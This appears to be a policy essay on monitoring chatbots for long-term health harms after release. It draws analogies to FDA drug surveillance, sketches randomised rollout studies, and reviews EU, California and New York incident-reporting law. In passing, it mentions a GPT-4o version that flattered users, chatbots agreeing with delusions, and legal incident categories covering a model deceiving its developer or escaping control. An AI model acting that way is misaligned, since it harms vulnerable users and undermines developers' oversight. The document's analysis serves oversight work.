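Several organisations each hold part of the evidence on whether a chatbot harms people. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that cloud providers and model developers know which products use a model, while the companies running those products know what people do with them. The people affected often have the evidence of harm. Someone would have to combine this evidence and decide in advance how to respond to the results.

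| Requirement | For a chatbot | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure denominators | Numbers of users, hours and conversations, by age and type of use | Mistaking growth in use for growth in harm |
| Records of model versions | Which version and settings each user had on each date | Averaging a harmful version with harmless ones |
| Outcome linkage | Usage data joined to the same people's later records | Treating what people type as what happened to them |
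| Comparison groups | Similar people with another version, or with no chatbot | Blaming the chatbot for illness that would have occurred anyway |
| Long follow-up | Months or years, including people who stop using it | Missing harms that appear late |
| Independent access | Outside researchers who choose their own questions | Relying on the figures a company chooses to publish |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | A written rule linking results to actions | Explaining away each warning as it arrives |
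| Authority to act | A named person or agency that can restrict the product | Finding a harm and leaving the product as it is |

Without version records, a short-lived fault can go unnoticed in data averaged over a longer period. The most flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for at most five days. If it had doubled the number of mental-health crises on each of those days, the 90-day total would have risen by only 5/90, or about 6%. An analyst who knew the dates could examine those days separately, but would miss any crisis that began later.

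Fixing thresholds in advance also helps control false alarms. Suppose analysts check 50 health outcomes every month and count a result as a warning if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. In 600 checks a year, they should expect about 30 warnings even if the chatbot is harmless. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would cut this to about one false warning every 17 years but would miss many small effects. Analysts could use the loose cutoff to start an investigation and the strict one to restrict the product.

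AI companies can also block outside research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who tests a chatbot for faults risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. That protection would let researchers test a model, but they would still need the company's usage data to study the model's users.

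Monitoring achieves little if nobody has the power to respond. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote a workshop participant who asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

### How drug safety uses reports and health records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a large database of suspected side effects of drugs. Patients and doctors can report them. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 days if the effect is serious and not already on the drug's label.

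The database doesn't show how many people took each drug, so analysts often compare the mix of complaints instead. The same method could work for chatbots. Suppose that 300 of 2,000 reports about a new model mention delusions (15%), compared with 5% of reports about other models. The ratio of three would justify a closer look. But the ratio also depends on the number of other reports. If the new model made fewer factual errors and the other 1,700 reports fell to 850, the same 300 reports of delusions would make up 26% of the total, and the ratio would rise to about five.

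The FDA can follow up a warning using Sentinel, a system that grew out of a 2007 law passed three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib. Sentinel's partners, mainly insurers and healthcare organisations, keep their own patients' records in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and each partner runs it and returns summary results. Analysts can then count how many people took a drug and how many of them fell ill, and compare the results with those for similar people who took something else.

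The FDA used both systems to assess the blood thinner dabigatran. After the drug went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, so the FDA needed to know whether dabigatran caused more than warfarin, the older alternative. In a pilot version of Sentinel, new users of warfarin had about twice the rate of serious bleeding of new dabigatran users. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding when dabigatran was new. A later study of Medicare patients was less reassuring, as it found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran than with warfarin, though less in the brain. The voluntary reports gave the FDA good reason to investigate, but it needed health records with a comparison group to begin to determine whether dabigatran caused more bleeding.

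### Where chatbots differ from drugs

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls drug surveillance the closest analogue to tracking the harms AI can do over months of use. But a company can change a chatbot several times a year under the same name, whereas a rofecoxib tablet contained the same active ingredient in 2004 as in 1999. By the time researchers have a year of evidence about one version of a chatbot, most users may be using another. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, two people using the same version can also get different answers to the same question.

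Nobody has defined a dose of chatbot use, either. Researchers could measure it in hours or messages, but an hour spent on recipes is unlikely to affect someone the same way as an hour spent discussing a delusion. Counting replies that agree with a false belief might be more relevant, but researchers would first have to decide which beliefs were false.

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, so they can weigh its risks against a known benefit. People use the same chatbot for homework, medical questions and companionship, so a restriction that protects some users could take away something that helps others.

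In some ways, chatbots are easier to study and fix than drugs. Chat logs are a more reliable record of use than prescriptions, because a patient may not take the prescribed tablets. A company can also change one kind of answer without withdrawing the product, and it can give different versions to randomly chosen users, as OpenAI did in its A/B tests.

### A study built around a model change

A company replacing one model with another could turn the change into an experiment. Suppose two million adults agree to let researchers link their chatbot use to their health records. The company gives the new model to a randomly chosen half immediately and to the other half three months later. The researchers compare how many people in each group had a psychiatric emergency visit during those three months. Before the study starts, they publish the outcome they will measure and the threshold for stopping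 the release.

| Outcome over three months | Expected in each group of one million | Rise the study would have an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric emergency visit | 4,000 | 6% |
| Emergency visit for self-harm | 400 | 21% |
| Suicide | 35 | 80% |

(The first two expected numbers are invented. The third uses the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year.)

The study could detect a fairly small rise in emergency visits but could miss a 50% rise in suicides. Emergency visits are therefore the better main outcome, although they are less serious than suicides and a chatbot might affect the two differently. A chatbot that persuaded more people to seek help could increase visits while making its users safer, so researchers would also need to look at why people came.

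Nobody outside the company would have to read the conversations. The company and the health insurers would each replace names and birth dates with codes, using the same secret method, and an independent centre would match the codes. The researchers would see only which model a person had, roughly how much they used it and whether they had an emergency visit. Coded data can still identify people, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details could help do so. The centre should therefore leave out exact times and destroy the matching key after the study. American researchers can also get a certificate of confidentiality, which protects study data from most court demands.

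The main weakness is that the volunteers would differ from other users. Someone who thinks the government is watching them is unlikely to let researchers link their chatbot use to their medical records. Random assignment would keep the comparison between volunteers fair, but the study could miss a harm that mainly affects people who refuse to take part.

Three months may also be too short, as it would have been for rofecoxib. The company could keep 100,000 volunteers on the old model for a year and compare them with 100,000 who got the new one. Assuming the same invented rate, this comparison would probably detect a 10% rise in psychiatric emergency visits. But the volunteers on the old model would miss any improvements, including safety fixes. And if both models were equally harmful, neither study would find a difference.

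Researchers would have to prepare well before a model is released. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on research with people. The company might have replaced the model by then. A permanent panel of volunteers, with consent and approval already in place, would let a study start on the day of release.

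The same panel could answer surveys about politics, which would help measure persuasion. It would be of little use for studying attackers, who have no reason to volunteer. To study attackers, investigators need companies to keep relevant logs for long enough and to report serious misuse quickly.

### What the existing rules require

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on workshops with more than 200 people. They cite a warning that incident reports may miss diffuse harms, and a suggestion that finding "delayed and diffuse impacts" may require long-term tracking of AI agents. Their report lists gaps and open questions but imposes no duties on companies. It covers how to measure AI systems but not wider social indicators, so it offers little guidance on linking AI use to people's later health.

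The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or certain other kinds of serious damage. Most general chatbots aren't in the high-risk category. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies that sign the code also promise to monitor their models after release and to give some independent evaluators access.

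US states have acted first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate the most advanced models and cover incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

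The definition is narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve someone stealing or tampering with a model, a developer losing control of it, or the model deceiving its developer. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a "single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

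- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encouraged a gunman would not meet this definition, however many people the gunman killed.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has happened. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028.

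Both laws also require developers to publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. These reports create a partial record of versions, but it is unclear whether a change in tone, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would count as a substantial modification.

California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, comes closest to covering mental health. The final text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires companies to report every year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* adds that the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post data from these reports online.

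A count of referrals is hard to interpret without the number of users, and a company that failed to notice suicidal users would report few referrals. A California Legislature analysis of a different version of the bill describes stronger requirements. Companies would have had to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits.

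| | Amount of use | Later outcomes | Outside scrutiny | Power over the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No routine count for chatbots | Reported incidents only | Some evaluators can test models | Regulators can restrict or withdraw it |
| California SB 53 | No | Reported incidents only | Companies must disclose outside evaluators' role | Mainly fines |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Reported incidents only | Companies must disclose outside evaluators' role | Mainly fines |
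| California SB 243 | No | No, only crisis referrals | The state posts data from the reports | Mainly lawsuits by injured people |

In November 2026, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to check against. An audit can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, but it may find nothing wrong if those procedures don't include checking what happens to users.

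### Whether a small rise would count as an incident

If a chatbot raises its users' risk of severe depression by 20%, one in six cases among them would not have occurred without it. Any of the cases could count as serious harm to someone's health under the EU's definition. But the provider of a high-risk system has to report a case only after finding a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and a company could argue that a one-in-six chance falls short. The company would also have to know about the cases, which mostly appear in medical records it never sees.

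California's definition would exclude this harm even if every case were known. Causing depression through conversation is not one of the three things the model must have done, even though a lawyer might argue that releasing a faulty update was a "single incident" with thousands of victims. New York's definition has the same gap. Williams and Scurrell argue that such high reporting thresholds are one reason published incident counts severely underestimate harm.

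A duty to report serious incidents therefore won't detect a small rise in a common illness. At best, it could make a company disclose the rise after someone else has found it. These duties are still useful for sudden events, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, where a deadline of hours or days makes sense.

Regular reports would suit diffuse harms better. American drug manufacturers must send the FDA safety reports every three months for the first three years after approval and usually every year after that, whether or not anything alarming has happened. AI companies could similarly report numbers of users, hours of use, version dates and the results of any comparison between versions. Governments could begin with the simplest figures. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest asking companies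 for data including the size of their user base and the amount of use by region. They note that a 2017 British law already lets the national statistics office require businesses to provide data.

### Acting on weak evidence

Two drugs for morning sickness show how acting too late or too soon can do harm. Doctors were slow to recognise that thalidomide caused birth defects. Bendectin's manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although large studies did not find that it caused them. American women then had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again.

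How much evidence is enough depends on what the action would cost. Suppose early data suggest that a new model causes 400 extra psychiatric admissions a month. Let *H* be the harm that an action would prevent if the warning is right, *B* the benefit it would take away in either case, and *p* the probability that the warning is right. Acting is worthwhile on average if

$$pH > B \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B}{H}$$

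Suppose the new model, if it is the cause, is responsible for all 400 admissions a month, and going back to the previous model would prevent them but take away benefits worth 20 admissions a month. Going back would be worthwhile if the probability that the new model is the cause were above 5%. Shutting down the chatbot completely might take away benefits worth 300 admissions a month, and would be worthwhile only above 75%. At a probability of 20%, waiting six months for better evidence would lead to 480 admissions on average, while going back to the old model for that time would lose benefits worth 120 admissions.

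These numbers are invented, and the real values of *H* and *B* would be uncertain and disputed. But the calculation shows why a company can reasonably withdraw an update on evidence that would not justify banning chatbots. Reverting to the previous model can have drawbacks, since some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and the previous model may have its own faults. If the model is openly downloadable, reverting may not be possible.

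Supporters of early action argue that waiting favours whoever profits from the delay. Williams and Scurrell think companies put off dealing with harms that develop through long use more than any others, because these "surface slowly and attribute poorly". Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as observed harm. Their argument is most persuasive where a test measures the dangerous behaviour directly, such as whether a model agrees with delusions, though such a test can't show how many people will end up in hospital.

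Collecting better evidence has drawbacks too. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, especially in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. Alternatively, *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring only aggregate patterns, such as a sudden jump in output or the same text appearing in many places, without following individual users over time.

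This protects privacy well and might reveal a coordinated propaganda campaign, but it could not link heavy use to later illness, because that requires following the same people over time. For health, linking records only for volunteers seems a better compromise. Most users' records would stay unlinked, although we would then know less about those users.

### Making developers show safety

Some people would go further and require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. NASA's rules also required proof of safety, but managers reversed that burden of proof during Columbia's last flight. The idea has some political support. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws and,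 depending on its wording, could end the reporting duties in California and New York.

The best argument for the proposal is that developers control most of the evidence. If regulators have to prove harm, a company that never checks what happens to its users has an advantage over one that does. Requiring companies to show that their systems are safe would remove that advantage.

However, a developer can't show that a product causes no harm at all, only that any increase in harm is below a chosen limit. If the limit were a 10% rise over the previous model, and the rates were the same as before, a study of psychiatric emergency visits would need about 430,000 people in each group for three months. A study of suicide would need about 12 million people in each group for a year, and about 1,700 people in each group would die by suicide during that year even if the new model made no difference.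 In both studies, a model that caused no increase would still have a one in five chance of failing.

No company could run the larger study before release, because the study would require releasing the model to millions of people. A strict rule requiring proof before release could therefore keep every new chatbot off the market, including ones safer than those already in use. It would also favour large companies, which can find enough volunteers. Such proof has limits even in medicine, since the FDA had approved rofecoxib.

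A more workable rule would require different evidence at different stages. Before release, a developer would have to show acceptable results on behaviors it can test directly, such as whether the model flatters users, encourages delusions or gives expert help with weapons. It would then release the model to a limited number of people, and could release it to everyone only after showing that common outcomes, such as emergency visits, stayed within the limit. For rare outcomes, it would have to supply the data for long-term studies but would not have to prove in advance that the model had no effect on them.

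Even staged releases would slow down useful improvements, and regulators would have to decide which changes were large enough to need one. If every small update needed one, companies might put off fixing known faults. Regulators could exempt urgent safety fixes, so that companies could release them at once and study them afterwards. They would need to check how often companies used the exemption, because a company in a hurry could describe almost any update as a safety fix.
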